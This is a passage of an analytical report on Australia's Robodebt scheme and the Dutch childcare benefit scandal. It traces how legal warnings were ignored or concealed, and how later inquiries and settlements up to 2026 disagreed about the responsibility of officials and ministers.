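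According to Leon, Robert responded to the opinion by saying "legal advice is just advice". He could not recall the conversation. They gave different accounts of a meeting on 8 November. Robert said he had instructed her to stop using the tax data to raise debts. Leon said she had suggested apologising to recipients, and he had replied that the government would "double down" and find other data. The Royal Commission thought he probably did say "double down", meaning that the government would look for other ways to recover debts without admitting a mistake. It found that Leon was the first to take steps to end averaging.

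Ministers and officials met outside the cabinet room on 12 November, before the Expenditure Review Committee considered the matter. Robert asked the Attorney-General, who said he agreed with the opinion. On 19 November Robert announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Pro Bono Australia reported that an internal email the same day told staff to calculate debts from actual earnings in the relevant fortnights. The scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020.

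### The Amato orders

Amato learned of her alleged debt of $2,754 in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. DHS had sent its letters to an old address. She filed her case on 6 June with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service.

DHS recalculated this debt too, cut it to less than two dollars and repaid the money. But her case continued, and the court set it for trial in December. In submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, her lawyers argued that a full tax year was an arbitrary period with no bearing on fortnightly entitlements. They argued that an average could show only some chance that DHS had overpaid her.

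The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the government conceded by letter on 25 November, the week before the hearing. Two days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. The government also accepted that the 10 per cent penalty was unlawful. It had to pay her legal costs and $92.06 in interest, according to Mondaq's *Robodebt, a government automated debt recovery system, is unlawful, Federal Court rules*.

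The judge never had to decide a contested argument, although news reports called this a ruling. The orders still made public a conclusion that tribunal members had been reaching in private for years. Masterton's case also ended after this result, according to List A's *Masterton v The Commonwealth (2019, Federal Court)* (2020), a notice from a group of barristers. Recalculating her debt had not ended it.

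### What made the department stop

The approaching trial probably contributed to DHS's decision to stop averaging. DHS had a legal opinion that left it without a defence, and within weeks it would have to defend averaging in open court or concede. The court orders did not cause the decision, because they came eight days after DHS stopped averaging.

| Legal advice | Who asked for it | First senior recipient | View of averaging | Time until DHS stopped |
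|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS chief counsel, 6 March 2018 | Leon | Leon | Defensible | 20 months |
| Clayton Utz draft, 14 August 2018 | Essex, at DSS | Essex | Not permissible | 15 months |
| Government solicitor's draft, 27 March 2019 | DHS, with Leon's agreement | Leon | Likely to fail in court | Almost 8 months |
| Solicitor-General, 24 September 2019 | DHS | Leon | Partly unlawful | 8 weeks |

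Clayton Utz had already reached much the same conclusion in a draft, but no court date was attached to it, and officials could leave it unfinished without anyone outside DSS noticing. The government solicitor's advice came during a court case, and DHS responded by seeking another opinion. Officials would have found it much harder to find a more authoritative lawyer than the Solicitor-General. The effect of his authority cannot be separated from that of the trial, because there is only one scheme to study. DHS had also faced a court case in February and carried on, which suggests that litigation was not enough while DHS could still hope to avoid a decision.

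### What the delay cost

DSS's lawyers had questioned averaging before DHS sent the first Robodebt letter. The government later wiped about A$1.75 billion in debts, including amounts recipients had already paid, all of which were raised after this first sound warning. Even after Carney's first ruling, DHS used averaging to calculate about 52 to 66 per cent of debts in each financial year from 2017-18 to 2019-20.

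While the legal advice went unused, the government also made the consequences of a debt harsher. In 2018 it extended interest charges to more of the debts. That June, Michael Keenan, then the minister, approved a proposal to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country and commented, "We can go harder with this measure."

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014-15 and 2021-22. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million.

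Recipients began a class action on the day Robert announced the end of averaging. It covered about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In a settlement the court approved in 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, which covered interest for some of them and legal costs. That would have been about A$173 each if divided equally among the whole group. The government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts of certain group members and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. A further settlement followed in 2025.

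## 2014 to 2026: the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In 2014, while DHS officials were drafting the proposal for Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. It suspected the agency of organising fraud, but had not first checked whether each family was entitled to the money. In a March 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, the senior legal specialist in the authority's benefits directorate, told its managers that this had been unlawful and they should compensate the parents. The managers discussed the memo the next day, but the government took more than two years to decide on compensation.

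Childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. The benefits directorate pays it in advance, so parents who turn out not to qualify have to pay money back. At the time, the directorate belonged to the tax authority, which is part of the Ministry of Finance. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for childcare policy.

### How parents lost their benefits

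After a benefit fraud made the news in the spring of 2013, parliament tightened the law. That September the tax authority set up a team, known as CAF, to pursue "facilitators". These were intermediaries, such as tax advisers and childminding agencies, that it suspected of organising fraud for their clients. The consulting firm's Dutch branch explains how such a case proceeded in PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a reconstruction commissioned by the finance ministry:

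1. The team received a tip about an intermediary, for instance from the municipal health service.
2. Staff retrieved data on the parents who used it, including their first and second nationality.
3. Investigators visited the agency or its childminders and passed their findings to the benefits directorate.
4. The directorate asked the parents for proof of their entitlement, and stopped paying them before the deadline for replying had passed. In a "hard stop", it also cancelled past benefits and demanded the money back.
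5. Staff examined the parents' documents and decided how much they could keep.

Officials called the 2014 case CAF 11, or Hawaï. The National Ombudsman later counted 232 families whose benefits the directorate had stopped, while a 2019 ministry document listed 302 parents.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, parents who had failed to pay part of their own contribution also lost their entitlement for the whole year. One mother's childcare bills for 2013 came to €11,891.00, and she could prove that she had paid all but €115.44, less than 1 per cent. The directorate argued that she had not paid her costs. She also left €1,556 unpaid in the last four months of 2014, after the directorate had stopped her advances. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled in her favour on both points in April 2019.

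Until March 2017 the same court consistently supported the strict rule. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that until October 2019 the administrative courts applied the legislation more ruthlessly than its text required. The inquiry committee also blamed parliament and the cabinet for passing a law without a hardship clause, and the tax authority for treating mistakes as fraud. Parents whom officials accused of malice or gross negligence could not arrange to pay in instalments.

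The Dutch directorate could cite years of court victories, which made internal warnings easier to dismiss than at DHS, which lost most of its comparable cases. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs still warned in August 2013, before the CAF 11 case, that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules.

### What the risk model did

The tax authority also used software called the risk classification model, which automatically selected high-risk benefit applications for staff to check. One of its indicators was the applicant's nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority could have achieved its aim with less intrusive data.

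The model could therefore make officials more likely to examine a non-Dutch applicant. It did not start the CAF investigations, which began with tips, or stop a whole group's payments. In CAF 11, reports from the health service led to an investigation, officials then stopped the payments, and staff assessed the parents' documents by hand. A more accurate model would not have prevented any of this. Robodebt's software, by contrast, calculated the debts itself.

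Human investigators also took nationality into account. CAF investigators explained in 2019 that they had looked for homogeneous groups, which they considered a possible sign of fraud. Of the 302 parents in CAF 11, at least 198 had Turkish nationality, in most cases alongside Dutch. The data protection authority found that using nationality to detect organised fraud was also discriminatory. The authority had begun investigating after a tip in April 2017. In July 2017, the directorate told the authority that it held no data on second nationalities, and did not correct this until April 2019.

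Most ordinary benefit decisions were highly automated. Staff often had to follow a strict decision tree, and the law gave them little discretion. Most jobs in the directorate required only a basic vocational qualification, and almost no one on its operational teams had advanced technical knowledge of the law.

### The Palmen memo

Palmen joined the directorate in September 2016 to build that expertise. She was the first person to hold the post and came from the main part of the tax authority, where legal specialists had an established place. Around the new year she learned that the managers had decided to place the job inside one of the directorate's four divisions instead of directly under the management team. She disagreed, and this was one of her reasons for leaving in May 2017.

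The National Ombudsman had announced an investigation into CAF 11 in November 2016, after a lawyer for some of the parents complained that their objections were being handled slowly. In December a manager asked Palmen to look at how the directorate was coordinating the case. On 8 March 2017 the directorate lost an appeal in the case. The Council of State held that the directorate had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments, and left in place a lower court's award of €7,112 to a parent for the first eight months of 2014.

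Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She considered the case against the agency for suspected fraud strong, but wrote that the directorate had undermined it by stopping the benefits on the wrong legal ground, violating several legal principles and reversing the burden of proof. She asked the managers how their staff could have investigated without work instructions, stopped 300 people's benefits in this way and left objections unanswered for two years.

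She advised them to uphold the parents' complaint and offer a settlement that compensated the parents in return for giving up further objections and appeals. She wrote that the directorate had "acted reprehensibly". She expected the Ombudsman to be highly critical, and warned that the matter would reach the state secretary, a junior minister, if the managers did not adopt the Ombudsman's recommendations.

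At 10.01 am on 13 March she emailed the memo to her manager and asked whether it was suitable for the management team. The manager forwarded it that afternoon to a colleague, who replied that the impact of their uncoordinated actions was shocking and that this would become "a very big matter". By 8.44 pm the director of the directorate had agreed to discuss it the next day.

The managers changed one sentence before sending the memo to the director. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal, and that she would have advised against appealing. They replaced this with the statement that a different choice could or should have been made. The change concealed that the directorate had appealed without asking its own legal specialist, but left her conclusions intact. Unlike the DSS lawyers' objection in Australia, her warning quickly reached the people who ran the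 operation, almost unaltered.

### What the managers did with it

The management team discussed the memo briefly on 14 March, at an away day without a formal agenda. Nobody had sent it to the team's secretary, who filed the papers for regular meetings. The memo had no date, addressee or signature. The minutes mention the court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation, but not the memo.

The director told PwC that the memo was not much of a surprise, because the Ombudsman's questions had already revealed the problem in outline. The director also thought the court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation carried more political and administrative weight, and chose to wait for the Ombudsman's findings without mentioning the memo to the head of the tax authority. The directorate had already changed its procedure in mid-2016 so that it no longer stopped benefits during investigations. The managers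 therefore saw part of the criticism as out of date, although the change did not help parents whose benefits the directorate had stopped in 2014.

The team asked staff to redesign how the directorate handled CAF cases, and they finished the redesign in June 2018. It also set up a working group to negotiate with the parents' lawyer. The group first met on 16 March, when Palmen had another appointment. By the following week the managers had added to their minutes that the directorate had certainly not acted correctly in a number of cases. On 28 March they recorded that staff were reviewing 48 appeals and had found many instances of carelessness.

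Even so, the working group rejected the settlement Palmen had proposed. One manager argued that it would shortchange parents, who could receive more by establishing their full entitlement and would lose the right to appeal if they settled. This concern was reasonable, since a settlement could have closed cases cheaply. But the group's alternative required parents to submit evidence again, and the directorate would recalculate benefits only for periods in which parents could prove they were entitled to them.

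At meetings on 10 April and 8 May, the lawyer asked for one settlement covering all her clients and additional compensation. She objected to submitting more documents because the directorate had previously left evidence unread, replied late and argued about what counted as proof. The directorate said the law did not allow a collective settlement. She suspended the talks in June, and a second attempt failed in September.

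The Ombudsman's report, published in August 2017, confirmed much of what Palmen had predicted. The Ombudsman found that the directorate had given too little weight to the parents' interests, treated them unfairly when it stopped their benefits, and handled their objections too slowly. In the official reply that November, the head of the tax authority accepted that the authority had gone too far in fighting abuse, and added that about half of the parents were still found to have no entitlement after reassessment. About half therefore did have some entitlement, which was a strong sign that stopping payments to the whole group had been wrong.

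According to the House of Representatives of the States General, the government regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems it had solved, and offered limited damages instead of compensation. A finance ministry evaluation in September 2019 concluded that the directorate had a one-sided view and had "reasoned away" the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report. Managers would have found it even easier to dismiss a memo that nobody outside the directorate had seen.

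### A question from the state secretary

Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, was still telling parliament in March 2019 that the fraud suspicions had been serious. The April court ruling raised more doubts. In May a new team leader in the directorate reviewed the original investigation and found no proper case file, only more than 1,000 documents, many of them duplicates, scattered across several locations. Officials had decided to stop the benefits before investigators made their second visit to the agency. The team leader concluded that the evidence did not justify what the directorate had done to the parents.

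This went further than Palmen's memo, which had questioned the treatment of the parents but not the basis of the fraud investigation. When Snel heard the results on 4 June, he asked whether anyone had expressed doubts before. The directorate's new national legal coordinator left the meeting to phone Palmen, who sent the memo at 12.20 pm. Officials began adding it to a factsheet they were preparing for Snel.

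Within a day, officials' account of the memo became more definite and less accurate. In the first draft, they described it as a memo to the management team. By that evening, they had written in a new draft that it had probably not reached the team and that they were still checking. In the version of 5 June at 1.42 pm, they stated that the team had neither scheduled nor discussed it. They had searched the management archive and found nothing, and Palmen had not been certain whether the memo was ever on an agenda. The 2017 managers whom PwC interviewed said that nobody had asked them for information for the factsheet. But the directorate's general director contacted another 2017 manager that week, who sent the correspondence with the parents' lawyer. The general director later concluded that this contact had been a way to follow up on the memo. The head of the tax authority phoned the former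 director on 4 June, but they did not discuss the memo.

On 7 June this factsheet disappeared from the set. PwC found no clear explanation, though interviewees thought colleagues had dropped it because the memo had not reached the top of the civil service. They also said its contents were no longer news after the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report, and the priority that week was finding a solution for parents. These reasons are plausible, but they do not answer Snel's question about who had raised doubts earlier.

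An email from 5 June looks more like concealment. An official at the tax authority's headquarters had sent a colleague the memo to find out whether the finance ministry had received it in 2017. The official then asked the colleague not to pass it on or save it in the ministry's document system, because it was an internal document of the directorate "that we would like to leave there". The official later said that a newly saved copy could have confused the search for who had known about the memo. In 2021 another official who had received the memo wrote that colleagues had deliberately kept it out of the ministry's archives.

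Both descriptions may be correct, because officials could have deliberately not saved it for an innocent reason. They did save the early draft factsheet on 11 June, with a note addressed to Snel, which suggests they were not trying to erase every trace. Snel said he had most likely not read it.

That same week, on 4 June, the finance ministry's most senior official learned that a former benefits manager had destroyed a CAF 11 file, and wrote that this could look like a "cover up". The manager said the file was destroyed as part of a clean-up under privacy rules. The head of the tax authority closed a preliminary investigation after it found no indication that the manager had targeted the information.

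Officials agreed on 17 June to invite people who had disagreed with the approach, including Palmen, to give a fuller picture of the period. She told PwC that nobody contacted her.

### How five searches missed the memo

Between 2018 and 2020, officials and auditors repeatedly looked for documents about CAF 11, but they either did not find Palmen's memo or decided it was outside their scope.

| Date | Search | Why it left out the memo |
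|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Internal auditors, at Snel's request | They searched a shared drive by file and folder name, while Palmen had saved the memo on a personal drive |
| June 2019 | Factsheets for Snel | Officials believed that the memo had not reached senior officials |
| November 2019 | Freedom-of-information request by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws | The request covered advice to political leaders, and the reply omitted the draft factsheets |
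| March 2020 | Central Government Audit Service's report on CAF cases | The auditors received it three days before publication and found nothing in it that answered their questions |
| August 2020 | Parliamentary inquiry's first demand for documents | The inquiry asked for papers sent to the deputy head of the tax authority or anyone more senior |

Three of these searches excluded the memo because they were meant to establish what ministers or top officials had known, and the memo had stopped at a lower level. Yet a warning that stops there helps explain why leaders did not act. The auditors excluded it in 2020 for a different reason, having already concluded that the top of the civil service knew about the problems by February 2014, three years before Palmen wrote to her managers.

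On 6 August 2020, Palmen herself sent the memo to the official collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. It was one of 31 documents that employees had volunteered. The official decided that it did not meet the inquiry's criteria, partly because earlier searches of the ministry's document system and senior officials' mailboxes had not found it. But colleagues had chosen not to save it in the document system a year before.

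The official recognised the problem and wrote to a colleague that the inquiry might later ask why the ministry had withheld documents that would have helped it. The director of the department handling the request replied that the ministry should supply only what parliament had demanded. The secretary-general, the ministry's most senior official, maintained that position in October. By then the ministry had given the inquiry the draft factsheet mentioning the memo. Members of parliament had also found the reference, and they asked for the memo on 15 October.

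The memo was missing from the inquiry's first set of documents. The House received a redacted copy on 20 October, and the inquiry committee received the memo without those redactions on 28 October. The ministry did not give the House an almost complete version until 4 December, after the public hearings. The committee published its report on 17 December.

In that report, the committee wrote that the government had supplied information late or incompletely, sometimes to achieve a particular legal or political result. It found that no leading politician or official had recognised how serious the problems were or taken responsibility for them. Because the committee's remit covered only ministers and the highest-ranking officials, it could not fully examine how managers in the directorate had handled Palmen's warning.

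### Whether the managers rejected the advice

In January 2021, the prime minister promised an independent investigation because officials' accounts of the memo were so unclear. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and politicians, and obtained digital records from 53. One member of the 2017 management team refused to take part, but PwC had access to their mailbox. The firm reconstructed events without judging individual conduct, and the ministry said it would not use the findings for disciplinary action unless they suggested intent or a crime.

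The investigation established that the managers had discussed the memo, contrary to the factsheet of June 2019, but it was less clear what they had decided. The national legal coordinator, who had held that post only since November 2018, wrote in 2019 and 2020 that the directorate had rejected Palmen's advice. The 2017 managers maintained that they had followed up on the memo through the working group and the redesign of their procedures.

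Some members of the working group said they did not know the memo, but another member referred in an email of 17 March 2017 to "the memo" from Palmen that the group had received the day before. That email, and a paper copy of the memo in that member's file, make it likely that the group had the memo at its first meeting.

The managers responded to the problems Palmen described, but they did not adopt her main recommendation, which was to accept that the directorate had wronged the parents and compensate them. They continued to treat the matter as a question of what each parent could prove. When the negotiations failed, they had no other plan for compensation, and there is little sign that the management team discussed the memo again.

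### Warnings about compensation

In November 2019 an advisory committee found that the tax authority had been institutionally biased in the CAF 11 case. Two reports in March 2020 showed that the problems extended to other cases, and the cabinet decided to compensate parents more widely. The cabinet initially expected several thousand victims. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC.

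NRC reported that at least 20,000 recipients of compensation had not been victims, and that senior officials and politicians had repeatedly ignored internal warnings about this. These recipients had each received €30,000 or more, which would amount to at least €600 million. The newspaper relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and on internal emails and memos.

The dispute concerned parents who qualified for compensation because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter first. The government considered this evidence of bias, because those parents had no chance to show that they were entitled to the money. But officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries knew that records of the letters existed but prevented the staff handling compensation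 claims from using them. Earlier in 2026, government auditors confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

The sources said politicians and senior officials feared that critics would accuse the government of treating citizens unfairly again. The finance ministry instead said that there had been a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the records were incomplete, and that the government had therefore decided to believe parents who said they had not received a letter. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not reliably determine how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

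The figure of 20,000 is therefore uncertain. A letter in the records also does not prove that the authority treated a parent fairly, since the CAF 11 parents had received requests for evidence and still lost their benefits before the deadline. But the ministry could have checked whether the warnings were sound without reassessing every file, by comparing a random sample of claims with the letter records and estimating how often they conflicted.

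Believing parents was an understandable policy after the authority had wrongly accused so many of them, and a mistaken payment did far less harm than a mistaken demand for repayment. If NRC's account is right, however, officials again acted on an assumption they could have checked against their own records. In 2014 they assumed that parents were probably committing fraud, and after 2020 they assumed that the letter records were unreliable. An organisation criticised for one kind of error may be unwilling to hear that it is now making the opposite one.

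## 2020 to 2026: the inquiries disagree on whether the warnings were hidden

DHS had known of the legal objections to averaging for almost five years when it stopped using the method. Between 2020 and 2026, two judges and three inquiries considered whether the people responsible had hidden those objections or failed to understand them. They disagreed, partly because they were answering different questions and had different evidence.

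The issue first came up in the class action that recipients began in November 2019. They sued for unjust enrichment and negligence, neither of which required proof that anyone had known the debts were unlawful. In September 2020, shortly before the trial, Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge handling the case, let them add claims alleging such knowledge (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, Murphy, 2020).

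The government settled before a trial could test these allegations. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) therefore had to decide only whether the settlement was fair and reasonable, which meant estimating the recipients' chances of winning. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients had no steady income. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and cited the saying that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

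Finn Pratt, the former DSS secretary, told the Royal Commission in November 2022 that this was "spot on". According to InDaily's *Robodebt debacle a ‘stuff-up’, not conspiracy* (2022), he could not think of a case where public servants had concocted a conspiracy.

### Three inquiries, three tests

Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, had much more evidence than Murphy. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. It had to establish who had set up the scheme, how and why they had done so, and how officials had dealt with concerns about it. A royal commission cannot convict anyone, and it does not have to prove its findings beyond reasonable doubt. In her preface, which the financial regulator APRA (2024) quoted in an internal summary, Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of a legal basis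 from coming to light.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). To refer someone, she needed only to consider that the evidence might raise a corruption issue. She was especially cautious about Scott Morrison, writing that the evidence raised the question of whether he had known the cabinet proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking.

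The public service ran its own inquiry into whether officials had broken their code of conduct. The standard of proof in such cases is the balance of probabilities, meaning that a breach must be more likely than not. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*, the inquiry found in September 2024 that 12 of the 16 people it considered had breached the code, 97 times in total. Some breaches involved misleading conduct, but others involved a lack of care and diligence, so an official could breach the code without being dishonest.

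The inquiry named only the two former DHS secretaries. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell and 13 by Renee Leon. These totals are a poor guide to blame, since the Royal Commission had credited Leon with taking the first steps to end averaging. One finding against Campbell was that she caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts were potentially inaccurate, as quoted in The New Daily (2024). That wording covers both knowledge and negligence, so it does not establish which explains her decision. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Robodebt Code of Conduct process* (2024) reported sanctions for four people who still worked in the public service and none for those who had already left.

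The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. After public complaints, an inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, began an investigation in April 2025. She had to decide whether any of the six had been dishonest in their official duties or otherwise corrupt. The NACC also applied the balance of probabilities, but Australian case law required stronger evidence for more serious allegations.

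In March 2026 the NACC found that Mark Withnell of DHS and Serena Wilson of DSS had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four had not. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because the law barred prosecutors from using key admissions the two had made to it, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme, but said that serious maladministration was not necessarily corruption.

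| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS | Deliberately misled the cabinet committee | Corrupt: deliberately misled DSS, but may not have meant to mislead the committee |
| Serena Wilson, DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
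| Annette Musolino, DHS | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS | Knowingly involved in misleading the committee, and stopped legal advice and the PwC report to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Took the proposal to cabinet without asking why it no longer mentioned a need for legislation | Not corrupt, and had no reason to realise the proposal was misleading |

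In June 2026, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the orders approving the 2021 settlement and approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million already paid. The recipients had added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which would have required proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Beach thought this claim was stronger for the years from 2017 than for 2015. He too was approving a settlement, so no court has decided what the officials knew.

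Beach also noted that many of the documents the Royal Commission made public had not been available to the recipients' lawyers in 2021, which helps explain why Murphy saw so little evidence of knowledge. The NACC still quoted his remark about stuff-ups and conspiracies in the closing pages of its report, although the record was much fuller by then.

### Whom Withnell meant to mislead

Both inquiries concluded that Withnell intended to mislead. He knew that DHS planned to average income, told DSS that it would not, and had the description of averaging removed from the proposal. The Royal Commission inferred that he also meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because he knew about the method and the DSS objection and helped write a document that mentioned neither.

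The NACC thought it possible that, by 26 February 2015, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton had persuaded Withnell that averaging needed no new law. If so, he believed the proposal's statement to ministers about legislation, and he deceived DSS to get past an objection he thought was mistaken.

Withnell, however, testified that he had always considered automatic averaging unlawful without new legislation. He also claimed to have told his superior, Malisa Golightly. The NACC doubted that he had always held this view because none of his many written messages to Golightly suggested he had told her, and neither Ryman nor Britton could recall him saying such a thing.

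Withnell also gave three incompatible accounts of the proposal. He told the Royal Commission that DHS had abandoned averaging before the scheme began. He told the NACC that DHS would average only after a full manual investigation, then argued in written submissions that there was too little evidence of what he had told DSS. The NACC called the second account a deliberate lie. If that account were true, DHS would have asked cabinet to approve a plan to recover more than a billion dollars without working out how to do it or what it would cost. In July 2015 Withnell had also edited a draft brief which stated that DHS raised debts from matched tax data when people did not respond.

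The NACC's distinction depends on what Withnell believed about the law. The document that went to ministers contained the same sentence that misled DSS, about not changing how income was assessed. Even if Withnell thought averaging was lawful, he knew the document did not tell ministers that DHS would use it. The NACC reasoned that the Department of Finance and other agencies must have understood that only averaging could produce the savings. But an official in another department who worked this out did not necessarily know that DSS had called the method unlawful.

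### What Morrison could have noticed

On 20 February 2015 Morrison signed a paper that recorded DSS's advice that the measure needed legislation. Less than five weeks later he took the cabinet committee a proposal stating that no legislation was needed. The cabinet handbook made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of their submissions. Holmes found that Morrison knew the proposal still involved averaging and should have asked why the advice had changed. If he had asked, Wilson would have told him that DHS had given up averaging, and on Holmes's findings he would have known that this was false.

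The NACC did not think the handbook settled the matter, because a minister answers for a department's mistakes whether or not he is personally at fault. It accepted Morrison's evidence that he saw no inconsistency between the two documents. Departments often disagreed early on and resolved their differences later, and ministers treated the final proposal as the departmental secretaries' guarantee that this had happened. Much of the evidence about how ministers used these documents came from Morrison, although no witness contradicted it.

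The NACC also disagreed with Holmes about what Morrison would have been told if he had asked. It thought that Pratt would have consulted Wilson, who would have consulted her colleague Murray Kimber, and that Morrison would have been told that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. This assumes that Kimber and his superior, Paul McBride, knew by 25 March that DHS still planned to average. Elsewhere in its report, the NACC says that both men were probably still unaware of the averaging that August. If so, Morrison would probably have received the answer that Holmes predicted. The finding that he was honest does not depend on this point, because a minister who noticed no inconsistency would not have been avoiding a question about it.

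The inquiries also differed on whether Morrison had asked officials to avoid new legislation. According to the Royal Commission's account, quoted by the news site Crikey, Golightly told Wilson that Morrison wanted to proceed "in a way that did not require legislative change". The NACC accepted Morrison's denial. Golightly has since died and gave evidence to neither inquiry, so neither could ask her whether Morrison had said it to her alone.

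The NACC added that Morrison would have spoken up if he had suspected a deception, because he would have foreseen that it would cause political damage when it came out. This argument is weak because Withnell also risked discovery and, according to the NACC's findings, misled his colleagues anyway.

Morrison could have influenced officials without giving an instruction. In passages quoted by Beach, the Royal Commission said Morrison had publicly promised to be a "welfare cop" and to find savings. Golightly sent Campbell a link to an interview in which Morrison made these promises. The Royal Commission thought such language encouraged officials to develop proposals that matched it.

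### Morrison's response

When the Royal Commission reported, Morrison "rejected completely" the findings against him, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023). He welcomed the NACC's report, writing in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that it cleared him of misleading cabinet and showed that officials had failed to give ministers accurate advice. He again expressed sympathy for the people affected.

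The NACC rejected the central finding against him, but parts of his statement go further than its report. He blamed DSS for having "withheld" its advice that the scheme required legislation. That advice was in the paper he signed in February 2015, but DSS failed to make sure that the March proposal repeated it.

He also wrote that the NACC had shown his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging was not untrue. The Royal Commission had specifically rejected his claim that officials told him it was an established practice. The minister Bill Shorten read out that passage at a press conference (Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). The NACC found that DHS had long averaged income as a last resort after a thorough investigation. It expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison this before the committee met.

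Finally, he wrote that the scheme's implementation began after he left the portfolio. That is true of the online system, but DHS started the manual version in July 2015, about two months before he left.

### Evidence heard in private

The NACC questioned the six people and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days between August and October 2025. Its law allows public hearings only when the circumstances are exceptional and a public hearing is in the public interest. The NACC did not regard a referral from a royal commission as exceptional. It also worried that public hearings could prejudice later trials, harm witnesses unfairly and reinforce inaccurate accounts of the investigation before it had established the facts.

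The case against private hearings is that the public cannot check the evidence that led the NACC to disagree with the Royal Commission. Holmes had livestreamed her hearings on many of the same events. The NACC's judgments of credibility are the hardest to assess, because readers have only the extracts it chose to publish. It found Withnell hesitant and evasive, and it accepted Morrison's account. The concern about trials was reasonable in 2025, although the NACC referred nobody for prosecution.

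Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* instead criticised the outcome, mainly because ministers could escape responsibility by saying that nobody had advised them. It also said that Withnell and Wilson were unlikely to suffer more than damage to their reputations.

The findings on who stopped the PwC report also depend on evidence from these hearings. The Royal Commission blamed Campbell, but the NACC thought it more likely that Golightly had acted without her. Golightly managed the contract, had tried to influence the review and feared criticism for mishandling the scheme, while Campbell denied under oath that she was involved. DHS still paid PwC's final invoice of A$469,622.45. The NACC's conclusion is plausible, but it shifts the blame to Golightly, who can no longer respond.

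### What concealment and ignorance explain

DHS officials twice removed the description of averaging from the proposal, in January and February 2015, without changing the method. Ignorance of the law is a poor explanation, because officials who thought the method was lawful and routine could have described it. The second deletion was also not just for brevity, since Withnell had told DSS that same morning that there would be no averaging. Haste is an equally poor explanation for why DSS's first reply to the Ombudsman in 2017 left out the legal advice, because someone had to remove it from the draft.

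However, both inquiries accepted that Ryman and Britton believed the averaging was nothing new in principle. Britton also disclosed the method to DSS in March 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a conspiracy to hide it. The evidence is stronger for deception at particular moments, when DSS or the Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme, than for a single plan lasting almost five years.

DSS withheld its lawyers' 2014 instructions from the Ombudsman, but this deception may have had less effect than intended. The NACC found an appendix to the Ombudsman's draft report in which his staff had already accurately explained how the averaging worked. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the reason remains unexplained.

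Ignorance and haste best explain the first months, but they explain less as time passes. By 2018, tribunal members and an outside law firm had rejected averaging, yet DHS continued it for more than a year.

Some of the ignorance was also avoidable, because Ryman in 2015 and Golightly in 2017 each put off legal advice that could have corrected it. Reckless indifference, the test in the misfeasance claim, may describe such conduct better than knowledge or innocent error. It applies to someone who recognises that an action may be unlawful and goes ahead without caring whether it is.

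### What pressure explains

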